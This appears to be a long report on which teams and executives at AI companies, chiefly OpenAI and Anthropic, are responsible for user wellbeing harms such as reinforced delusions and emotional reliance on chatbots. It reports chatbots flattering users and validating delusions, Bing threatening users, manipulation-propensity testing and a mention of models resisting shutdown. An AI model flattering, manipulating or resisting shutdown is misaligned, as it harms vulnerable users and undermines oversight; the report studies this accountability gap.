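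In the framework, OpenAI promised to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on wellbeing, and linked to its research with MIT on users' emotions. But this left the subject with researchers, who at the time could not get the product team to adopt a break reminder. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list in the same revision but, unlike persuasion, kept them in the framework as a "research category", which commits staff to developing tests and reporting to the Safety Advisory Group.

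Keeping persuasion on the list might not have protected users like Brooks. A test of whether a model can change someone's mind may miss a model that agrees too readily with what the person already half believes.

OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again in May 2026, when it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

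The systemic risks in this document include contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Fifty deaths is a far lower threshold than thousands, but if more than 50 users died after separate conversations, their deaths probably wouldn't count as a single incident.

The same document describes an incident response plan that might cover wellbeing harms. OpenAI gives the plan a broad scope, and its staff may learn of an incident from a support ticket, an employee, a regulator or the press. But the published document leaves out the plan's definition of an AI safety incident, so an outsider can't tell whether a brother's letter about his sister's delusion would count as one.

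### Google's manipulation threshold and Anthropic's policy

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its own. It introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The definition covers models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

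Most of that could describe a delusional spiral, but the word "misused" doesn't fit. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), classes manipulation, along with weapons and cyberattacks, as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. Brooks's conversations involved no threat actor.

Google DeepMind's tests may be more useful for wellbeing than its definition. In one study, researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model without it (Google DeepMind, 2026). Afterwards, they measured participants' attitudes and behavior. They assessed both how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it. OpenAI's capability tests don't include this second kind of measure, which concerns what a model tends to do. Researchers could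 use a similar design to test whether a chatbot strengthens a false belief that someone already holds.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind also created a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but not severe. It set these levels for weapons and misaligned models but not for manipulation, and may add more. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tier but called the framework's governance section thin and criticized its reliance on internal judgment. Google DeepMind leaves risks outside the framework to Google's wider "AI responsibility and safety practices".

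Anthropic sets an even higher bar. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic says other risks matter too, and that it addresses them through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

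The Anthropic-led study of dependence among Claude users shows that a company's researchers can examine wellbeing harms directly, but such a study doesn't determine who must act on its findings. The policy also commits Anthropic to systematic assessments of Claude's "behavioral patterns and propensities". These might well detect flattery, but Anthropic lists them among its preparations for automated research, so finding a wellbeing problem would be incidental to their purpose.

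### Four harms under the written policies

The table below applies the written policies to four cases. The last column is an inference from the documents and each team's usual functions. Staff may do more in practice than the policies require.

| Harm | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's framework | Anthropic's policy | Usage rules | Team the harm would reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
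| Help with a bioweapon | Tracked category | Misuse threshold | Capability threshold | User at fault | Frontier-risk team, with trust and safety acting on the account |
| Fraud by a user | Below the bar | Outside the listed risks | Outside the listed risks | User at fault | Trust and safety |
| Reinforced delusion | Fails at least one criterion | Outside, unless a threat actor is manipulating people | Outside the thresholds | Usually nobody at fault | None by rule; safety researchers or the model behavior team may take it up |
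| Emotional reliance | Fails several criteria | Outside, unless a threat actor is manipulating people | Outside the thresholds | Usually nobody at fault | None by rule; the product team may see only a regular user |

Fraud is the most informative comparison in the table, because trust and safety staff look for it and act on it even though ordinary fraud is no closer to a catastrophe than a reinforced delusion is. The high bar for catastrophic risk therefore can't fully explain why no team handles delusion. Fraud also has an offender, and companies have built a second system to deal with offenders. A harm that involves neither a catastrophe nor an offender falls outside both systems, so it gets attention only if someone at the company chooses to take it up.

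Emotional reliance is harder to classify than delusion. A delusion looks like an emergency once someone notices it, but mild dependence is hard to call an injury, and it becomes serious so gradually that a reviewer would struggle to say when a policy should apply.

### The advertisement for a Head of Preparedness

At the end of 2025, it briefly looked as though OpenAI might make its frontier-risk team responsible for mental health. On December 27 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company was hiring a Head of Preparedness. He described the effect of models on mental health as "something we saw a preview of in 2025", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*. By then, families had filed several wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that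 the new executive would work to reduce harms to users' mental health as well as cybersecurity risks.

Altman's invitation to applicants was narrower and covered only cybersecurity, the release of biological capabilities, and the safety of systems that can improve themselves. These challenges match the framework's three tracked categories.

OpenAI's job listing for a *Head of Preparedness* was narrower still. It sought someone to run the Preparedness Framework by building tests of frontier capabilities, working out how those capabilities might cause severe harm, and overseeing safeguards in areas such as "cyber, bio". Experience in cybersecurity or biosecurity was an advantage. The listing's only mention of mental health was in its description of employee benefits. But it also asked the new head to refine the framework as new risks emerged, which could have included proposing to add users'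 wellbeing.

The post had changed hands often. Engadget reports that OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry in July 2024 and gave the role to two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng. Weng left the company within months, and in July 2025 Quiñonero Candela announced a move to recruiting. Many of the delusions that Morrin and colleagues later analyzed began around then.

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman said the company needed strong safety measures as it worked on "extremely powerful models", and Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Neither remark concerned mental health. About five months later Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI, TNW reported. OpenAI disputed that it had disbanded the team.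 It told TNW that it had research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improvement, but did not mention one for wellbeing.

OpenAI's job ads for more junior roles fit the same pattern. The company describes the Preparedness team's focus as threats that could become extremely severe in *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, and as catastrophic risks in *Data Scientist, Preparedness*.

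No public evidence shows that the role ever covered mental health. Scandinaro may have advised on it informally, and OpenAI may have given the work to someone else without announcing it. But a reader of Altman's post could reasonably have thought that OpenAI was about to put someone in charge of addressing these harms. A regulator or board member who wants to know what an executive is responsible for should ask to see the written duties.

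### Whether to widen the frameworks

The main argument for including wellbeing is that harm to many people is severe even if it happens to them one at a time. Five thousand people who each suffer a grave psychotic episode are no better off than 5,000 people injured in one attack. OpenAI's definition counts the dead and injured, and it's hard to see why people's suffering should matter less because it was spread over a year.

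Counting a wellbeing harm as a safety risk would also bring money and authority to the work of preventing it, since a company will evidently accept large costs and delays for a harm it has classified as severe. In August 2026 OpenAI described how it now responds when its monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Staff from the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company also paused part of its training for two weeks.

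OpenAI and Anthropic both defend a narrow scope as a way to focus attention. OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on catastrophic risks rather than grow to cover all the company's obligations.

A committee that handles both wellbeing harms and catastrophic risks could easily spend its time on wellbeing harms, because they produce new cases every day, while a catastrophe may produce none until it happens. BP had a similar problem when it took a falling rate of common injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions. The committee could also neglect wellbeing harms when a more urgent risk came up. In August 2026, a proposal to change how ChatGPT responds to sleepless users would have reached OpenAI's leaders while they were deciding whether they could safely go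 on training Astra. The proposal would probably have had to wait, and it might have waited again during the next emergency. The two kinds of risk also need different specialists, since an expert on pathogens has no particular skill in recognizing mania.

Google DeepMind's lower tier is a partial answer because it shows that a company can write down a lesser risk and apply proportionate safeguards without treating it as a catastrophe. A lower tier for wellbeing would still fit awkwardly into a framework built on capability thresholds and threat actors, and it would give the same committee more work.

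The argument about attention is therefore a good reason for keeping wellbeing out of the catastrophic framework, but not for leaving it without a framework of its own. A separate policy could keep the useful parts of the existing ones, such as thresholds fixed in advance and a named group that must receive the results. It would need different criteria, under which staff would add up harm across all users over months, measure how the ordinary product behaves in long conversations, and count a harm even if it develops slowly and someone could still stop it.

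## Finding out who holds the work at each company

A separate wellbeing policy would need a named group to receive its results, and some AI companies already employ people who could belong to one. OpenAI has a head of mental health and well-being product policy, and Anthropic has a head of user well-being policy. But outsiders can't tell from a title whether its holder could delay a release. The jobs also change hands quickly. Of the three people at OpenAI most closely linked with this work in late 2025, two had left their posts by mid-July 2026 and the third had joined Anthropic.

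### What public sources can establish

Outsiders learn about these jobs from titles, job listings, company posts, press reports and system cards (documents that companies publish with a new model to describe how they tested it). Most of this is decent evidence that the work exists, but much less of it helps establish how much authority the jobs carry.

It is easy to read too much into a job listing. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* describes a team whose focus areas include mental health and teen safety, but the person hired would write rules on chemical and biological risks. Someone searching the company's careers page for "mental health" would find this listing and might mistakenly count the role as mental health work.

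Companies also use the word "own" in job listings. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Youth* listing describes the job as "owning products end-to-end", and in another listing OpenAI wanted an engineer to own the development of internal safety tools. In both cases, owning something means being in charge of building it. An employee can own a break reminder in this sense without having a duty to find out whether it helped anyone.

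Company posts are useful because people can later hold the company to them, but they often name the company or a team rather than a person. When OpenAI announced that outside experts would advise it on wellbeing, it added that "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make". This rightly keeps the company from blaming its advisers, but it doesn't identify which employee will have to explain a bad choice. System cards have a similar limit, since a good score in a simulated conversation about suicide doesn't show who could have stopped the release if the score had been bad.

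Press reports can come closest to showing who has authority, because a reporter can describe a disagreement and find out who won. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Both groups may have had reasons to slant their accounts, and probably few of them saw everything that happened. Reports of reorganizations are even less reliable. Constantin (2026) had to add OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article about the reported breakup of the frontier-risk team, a day after it first appeared.

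Many of the pages that name the person in a role are undated, and a speaker's biography can stay on a conference website for years after the speaker has changed jobs. An undated source shows only that the person held the job at some point, and even a dated one shows only that they held it on that date.

### The Replika dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff were arguing over emotional dependence on chatbots about two years before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, outside developers could build products on the company's language model, including Replika, an app for creating an AI friend. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said many users fell in love with their companions and sexual exchanges were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Steven Adler, who worked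 on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled these posts to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

When Replika boomed during the pandemic, OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it more closely. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found some of the answers disturbing. She and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model. Other employees replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two sides argued in memos and on Slack. Eventually OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid developers to use its tools for "adult content".

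The researchers had the information, but OpenAI's lasting response was a usage rule about sex. Sex is fairly easy to define and forbid, but much of the researchers' alarm was about dependence, and people can become just as dependent on a chatbot that never says anything sexual. The rule was also aimed at outside developers, and as far as the public account shows, it gave nobody at OpenAI the job of watching for dependence on its own products.

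In 2023 Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI's staff discussed this as a case of a misaligned model that might manipulate people. In 2024 outside testers of a new voice feature told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended, and the feature prompted safety researchers to begin the study with MIT. This was OpenAI's first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which by then had been public for well over a year.

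Krueger left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. She later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her opponents' argument about adults' freedom also had some merit, and it came up again in October 2025 when Altman announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults.

### The teams that shape ChatGPT's replies

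OpenAI's Model Behavior team made ChatGPT warmer over several years. The company consulted the team before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The team warned that the new version felt off and was too eager to validate users, but it could not stop the release.

That September, OpenAI reportedly moved Model Behavior into post-training, the division that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The team would report to Max Schwarzer, while its founding head, Joanne Jang, would start a new group, OAI Labs. This comes from a brief summary on the news aggregator Ground News, *News from nerdschalk.com*, which is weak evidence and more than a year old. If the summary is right, the people who judge ChatGPT's personality now work alongside some of the people who train it. Schwarzer is the last reported head of this work but may not be the current one.

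The Model Policy team has a similar name but a different job. It writes policies for how models should handle sensitive subjects and defines the criteria for testing whether they do. The team belongs to Safety Systems, the department that makes sure OpenAI's models are safe to release. An older copy of OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* already listed how a model should respond "in mental health contexts" among the team's main concerns. Elsewhere OpenAI described a role on the team as "embedded in our research teams". This team probably has the most direct say of any group at OpenAI in what ChatGPT should tell a user who feels invincible after two nights awake.

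Andrea Vallone founded Model Policy at OpenAI. In her last year there, she led the company's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Gizmodo reported in November 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team, which works on risks from the models themselves. She reports to Jan Leike, who also left a senior safety job at OpenAI.

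Vallone founded the team, and the policies it wrote presumably stayed in place after she left. It is less clear whether anyone inherited her standing with the people who train and release the models. In its current listing for the team, OpenAI still includes mental health in the remit but doesn't name the person in charge.

Johannes Heidecke ran Safety Systems at OpenAI from 2024. In June 2025 he gave colleagues a presentation on his staff's work to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards, employees approached him at lunch or on Slack to offer help, and some described the difficulties of relatives and friends. His staff later produced OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025. This suggests that by late 2025 Safety Systems knew more than most of the company about users in distress.

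Safety Systems also works on related questions. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* describes a group whose topics include the effects of anthropomorphism, the habit of treating an AI like a person. That research could help explain emotional reliance, but the listing is for a researcher, not someone who would decide what to do about the results.

Heidecke left in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety staff under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of Safety Systems (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, 2026).

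### Fidji Simo's mental health initiative

Fidji Simo was the most senior person publicly associated with the problem for about a year. She joined OpenAI in August 2025 as CEO of Applications, after running Facebook's main app and then the grocery delivery company Instacart. Mental health was one of her first initiatives, according to *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025). She oversaw the introduction of parental controls for teenagers' accounts and said OpenAI was working on ways to predict users' ages.

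Simo managed everything outside Altman's areas, which Paoli lists as research and computing infrastructure. Under that division, she could order a new ChatGPT feature, but the researchers who trained the model worked under Altman. Engineers can build parental controls and age prediction around a model. A model's tendency to agree with a deluded user comes largely from its training, so correcting it would have needed the researchers' cooperation.

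One sentence about Simo's duties is limited evidence, since senior executives regularly negotiate across such boundaries. She described the work as catching undesirable behaviors and then refining "our models". She also said new safety problems appeared every week as OpenAI launched features, which suggests that her staff were learning about harms from the finished product. She was responsible for both the mental health initiative and getting people to use ChatGPT.

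*Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that Simo's title had changed to CEO of AGI deployment by the time she gave up the job in July 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) She wanted to concentrate on recovering from a chronic illness and stayed on as a part-time adviser, according to eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role to Prioritize Health* (2026). The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* reports that she worked on the transition with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, but this doesn't show that he took over the mental health initiative. An initiative assigned to a person rather than a post can easily lapse when that person leaves, without anyone deciding to end it.

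### Teenagers, adults and Sara Johansen's job

OpenAI's arrangements are clearest for young users. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth well-being and families, works on teen safety, products for families, and partnerships with organizations such as Common Sense Media, according to an undated Family Online Safety Institute biography, *Lauren Jonas*. She previously led youth wellbeing efforts at Meta.

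OpenAI's Youth Well-Being team can build features as well as recommend them. The October 2025 job listing *Engineering Manager, Youth Well-Being* described a product team with its own engineers, working alongside designers, data scientists and policy experts. A later listing for a product manager attributes age prediction, parental controls and access to crisis support to the team. Of the teams whose work on wellbeing OpenAI has described publicly, this one comes closest to having the resources an owner needs.

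In 2025 the team belonged to OpenAI's Integrity group, which was a slightly odd place for it. The group's purpose, according to OpenAI's *Product Manager, Sensitive Deployments*, is to understand, prevent and respond to misuse, but a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night is not misusing it. Whoever runs the group has to remember that part of it exists for a different kind of problem.

Other teams are also responsible for teenagers. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised for a youth policy manager in its product policy department. OpenAI's *Product Policy* (2026) gives this person the job of maintaining standards for how products are "designed, launched, and operated" for young people, including standards on wellbeing. Model Policy works on how models should respond to teenagers. This division makes some sense, since building parental controls and deciding how a model should answer a frightened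 15-year-old take different skills. But if that 15-year-old came to harm, each of the three teams could truthfully say that part of the problem was another team's responsibility.

For adults, Sara Johansen comes closest to being the named holder of this work at OpenAI. She first advised the company from outside, as a member of a council whose role is to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy use (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). By August 6, 2026, she was its head of mental health and well-being product policy, the title given beside her quotation in OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). The move could matter a good deal, because an outside adviser sees what the company chooses to show, while an employee can ask colleagues for data and attend the meetings where they make decisions.

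How much Johansen can do depends on what "product policy" means at OpenAI. If her staff only write rules for users, the job is a poor fit for the problem, since Allan Brooks broke no rule. But OpenAI's advertisement for the youth policy manager, posted nine days earlier, gives the same department a wider role. The new manager would turn policy into product requirements and escalation paths, which set out how staff pass a warning to someone who has the authority to act on it. If Johansen's job works the same way, she can set requirements for ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's post does not mention whom she reports to, how many people work for her, or whether product teams must accept her requirements.

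The product policy department also handles OpenAI's work with outside experts. *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships* describes a job managing the "advisory structures" that bring independent expertise into the company's decisions, so Johansen's department may now manage the council she used to sit on. OpenAI also works with more than 260 mental health experts. A company can get good advice from outside experts without settling who must act on it.

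On the most recent evidence, Johansen is responsible for mental health policy and Jonas for young users and their families. The Model Policy team, under whoever now leads Safety Systems, writes the standards for the model's replies, and post-training staff appear to control its tone. Altman can overrule all of them, and Glaese can overrule the safety staff, but both are responsible for far more than wellbeing. Nobody has visibly taken Simo's place as an executive whose stated priorities include mental health.

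### Anthropic's Safeguards team

In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that its Safeguards team "leads our efforts" to ensure that Claude handles conversations about emotional support appropriately.

The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) presents it mainly as a defense against misuse, staffed by people who understand how "bad actors" try to break systems. But the team also uses a framework that covers psychological harm and harm to individual autonomy, along with physical, economic and societal harm. The framework therefore has a category for what happened to Brooks, which Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk lacks. But it considers the "likelihood and scale of misuse", so it still fits poorly when the user has no bad intentions.

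Ryn Linthicum is Anthropic's head of user well-being policy and leads a team that works on child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content, according to an undated speaker biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*. Linthicum has a master's degree in clinical psychology and previously led TikTok's global policy team for mental health. Human trafficking is an unexpected subject for a wellbeing team because the victim may never have used Claude, so the team evidently handles abuse by users as well as harm to them.

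Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being*, an undated listing for a job in Safeguards, gives the clearest description of the second kind of work. The manager would focus on mental health, sycophancy, delusions and emotional attachment, which are nearly all the harms that no framework for catastrophic risk covers. Anthropic prefers candidates with an advanced degree in psychology, psychiatry or a related field. The duties include drafting policies, designing tests, reviewing flagged conversations and helping other teams design interventions. Someone in this job could learn a lot about how Claude affects people, but none of the listed duties involves approving or refusing a release.

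A team that handles both kinds of work may find it easier to assign people to harms that have offenders. Anthropic's job posting *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being* describes a role that would start with expanding enforcement on child safety and might include other work later. Child safety is an obvious priority, and one vacancy is little evidence of how the whole team spends its time. But work on delusion and dependence will always compete with such emergencies if the same team handles both, much as it would on a committee for catastrophic risks.

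The Safeguards team can influence how Anthropic trains Claude. Its staff and the fine-tuning teams, which adjust a model's behavior late in training, discuss what Claude should and shouldn't do. When Safeguards staff find a problem, they can work with those teams to change the training or the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation. Anthropic describes this as collaboration but doesn't say what happens when the two sides disagree.

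A result Anthropic published in December 2025 shows why that matters. Its staff had newer models continue older conversations, including some in which Claude may have flattered the user. Haiku 4.5, a small model, corrected course 37% of the time, while the larger Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic said it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

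The decision may well have been sound, since Opus 4.5 did very well on Anthropic's other sycophancy test and a chatbot that argues with everything is not very useful. But Anthropic's post does not identify who decided how much pushback to give up for a friendlier model. Safeguards could have made the decision, advised on it, or discovered it afterwards in the test scores, and each possibility would imply something different about who leads.

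At Anthropic, Kamya Jagadish of the Product Public Policy team also covers user wellbeing and child safety, according to FOSI's *Kamya Jagadish*. Vallone joined the alignment team, but her move alone doesn't show that she still works on users' mental health. Anthropic has no obvious counterpart to OpenAI's product team for teenagers, probably because it requires users of its Claude.ai app to be 18 or over and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

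### The rules that Meta's departments approved

In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. These included romantic or sensual conversation with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

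According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta therefore had reviewers with quite different expertise, though some may have signed off without reading the rules. The passages stayed in until a reporter contacted the company.

This could have happened in several ways. Each department may have checked the document only for problems in its own field, with lawyers looking for legal exposure and engineers asking whether contractors could apply the rules consistently. Some approvers may never have reached the passages in the 200-page document. Or people may have objected to the passages and been overruled. Neither Reuters's account of the document nor Meta's description of the passages as erroneous shows which explanation is right. If the passages contradicted company policy, someone responsible for that policy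 should have caught them.

Meta's case is a warning against treating many signatures as evidence of careful review. A long list of approvers may be worse than a short one, because each person who signs can assume that the others have read more carefully. Someone fully responsible for the passages would have had to defend them to Reuters personally, and would probably have read them with that in mind.

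### Google, Microsoft, xAI and Character.AI

It is harder to find out who does this work at the other large chatbot companies, and a missing name in the table is not evidence that nobody there does it.

At Google, an outsider would have to look in at least two places. Google DeepMind develops the models, but staff elsewhere in Google may handle the risks that its framework leaves out, and so may do most of the work on wellbeing. Fortune (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, which may have changed any informal understanding about who handled what.

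Responsibility can be divided between companies as well as within them. When the Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023, Microsoft ran the product and OpenAI had supplied the underlying technology. Replika likewise ran its product on OpenAI's technology in 2020. In such cases it is worth asking both companies which of them watches for harm to users, because each may believe the other does.

Character.AI and xAI offer characters designed for companionship. At such companies, attachment to the chatbot is close to what customers pay for, and the staff who write the characters probably affect emotional reliance more than any safety team could. A search for whoever handles emotional reliance should start with those writers and with whoever can tell them to make a popular character less absorbing.

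### What the comparison shows

The table gives the last known holder of each function. A blank means only that the sources discussed here don't supply the entry.

| Company | Function | Named holder | Source | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Mental health and wellbeing product policy | Sara Johansen | OpenAI | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Youth wellbeing and families | Lauren Jonas | FOSI | |
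| OpenAI | Safety Systems, which includes Model Policy | Saachi Jain (interim) | The Next Web | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Model Policy team | | OpenAI | |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's tone, within post-training | Max Schwarzer | Ground News | September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Executive lead on mental health, after Simo | | | |
| Anthropic | Safeguards, the lead team | | Anthropic | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | User wellbeing policy | Ryn Linthicum | ASU+GSV Summit | |
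| Anthropic | Fine-tuning of Claude's behavior | | Anthropic | August 2025 |
| Meta | Approval of chatbot content rules | | Reuters | August 2025 |
| Google | | | | |
| Microsoft | | | | |
| xAI | | | | |
| Character.AI | | | | |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both put wellbeing in the title of someone who works on policy. This is a natural way to start, because a policy expert can define a harm before anyone knows how to prevent it. But at both companies other people train the model, so the people whose titles mention wellbeing must influence it indirectly. Safeguards has a documented way to reach the training staff at Anthropic, as does Model Policy at OpenAI, but it is not clear how Johansen's department fits in.

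Several of these people came from social media companies. Jonas, Simo and Jagadish had worked at Meta, and Linthicum at TikTok. They presumably know a great deal about vulnerable users, teenagers and products that people struggle to stop using. But content policy staff at a social network mostly judge what users post, while at a chatbot company the harmful reply comes from the company's own product, so someone used to removing users' posts would now have to ask colleagues to change what they had built.

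Outsiders can't see budgets, reporting lines below the top few executives, or what happens when a policy team objects to a release. They also can't see informal influence, which may matter more than any of these. A policy manager whom the head of training trusts might get a model changed with one message, while someone with a more senior title might wait weeks for a meeting. Someone with access to a company's records could learn more from the file on one recent model than from all of the company's job listings, if the file recorded who saw the wellbeing results and who decided they were good enough.

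## Choosing where the owner sits and what they can decide

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people with wellbeing in their job titles work on policy, while other people train the models. That may be the best arrangement or just the easiest to set up. Anyone creating the job has to decide which part of the company it belongs to and what its holder can do without a colleague's approval. Someone who works beside the researchers can get a model fixed before release, but may find it hard to tell them it isn't ready.

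An owner could sit in model research, in the product organization, in trust and safety or product policy, or in a separate office that can stop a launch. The entries below are based on what such teams normally do, and a chief executive could change any of them.

| Placement | What the owner can see | What the owner can change | Whose targets the owner answers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model research | Training data, test results and early versions of the model | How the model replies | The head of research, who wants better models on schedule |
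| Product organization | How often, how long and at what hours people use the chatbot | Features, reminders and default settings | The head of product, who wants more users and revenue |
| Trust and safety or product policy | Flagged conversations, reports about accounts and advice from clinicians | Usage rules and accounts, plus requirements that other teams may be free to ignore | The head of policy, who wants clear rules and few scandals |
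| Separate office | Whatever other teams have to hand over | Whether a launch goes ahead | The chief executive or the board |

### Inside model research

The people who train a chatbot are best placed to correct its habit of agreeing with deluded users. If the owner were on the training team, they could ask for a new test early enough to act on the result. An owner elsewhere would have to rely on warnings and reminders, which don't change the chatbot's replies.

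OpenAI made roughly this argument in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. Zeff reported in Wired that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them closer together. This had given the company "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than it had ever had. Chen also said publicly that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

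The case for involving wellbeing specialists early is strong. OpenAI's staff traced the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update to the weight they had given users' ratings. If a wellbeing specialist had been present when engineers chose that weight, the Model Behavior team might not have had to object to a finished product.

According to The Next Web, critics replied that safety staff who work under a research leader are less independent than staff who report directly to the top of the company, and find it harder to delay a launch. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, notes that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. If safety staff want to hold back a model and the researchers want to release it, the disagreement goes to the executive responsible for producing models. Chen's memo gives the critics some support, since a safety team would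 have to resist pressure from the faster pace he described.

Neither side has much evidence about results. By The Next Web's count, OpenAI has put safety under a research leader twice in less than two years, but outsiders can't compare how many harmful releases it avoided under each arrangement. An earlier episode suggests that working in research does not guarantee a team resources. In 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, a research team that studied how to control future AI far more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

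### Inside the product organization

Product staff can notice emotional reliance more easily than researchers can. It develops over weeks of use, and product staff have the records that show a user's sessions getting longer and later. They can also build a remedy quickly and test whether it helps.

OpenAI's slow adoption of break reminders is a good argument for this placement. The safety researchers who studied heavy users with MIT ran a month-long trial and surveyed more than 4,000 people, and they published the results in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders were getting strange emails that same month from users who believed ChatGPT had revealed the mysteries of the universe to them. The researchers had the idea of a break reminder but were unsure how hard to press it on the product team, and it lapsed for months. By September 2, OpenAI listed break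 reminders among the features it had already introduced for all users.

Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT fell in May, after the researchers' finding but before the reminder feature. A reminder might not have stopped him, since he was talking to the chatbot for 14 hours a day and could have dismissed it with one click. But the product team could have found out fairly easily what reminders do. Colleagues' doubts about the size of the researchers' study were a good reason to run a larger trial rather than do nothing, because a reminder is easy to remove if it turns out to be useless. An owner inside the product organization could have ordered that trial without persuading another department.

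The same owner would have been in a difficult position in October 2025, when Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned this from four employees with access to the company's Slack. Turley said that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to the memo that set the 5% growth target for daily users.

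Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), a column whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, explains why the target was awkward for safety. OpenAI had made its model less sycophantic after the problems in the spring, and people then used ChatGPT less. Usage had been flat since the summer, while Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. In early December, Altman raised the alert level to "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT before working on advertising and other projects.

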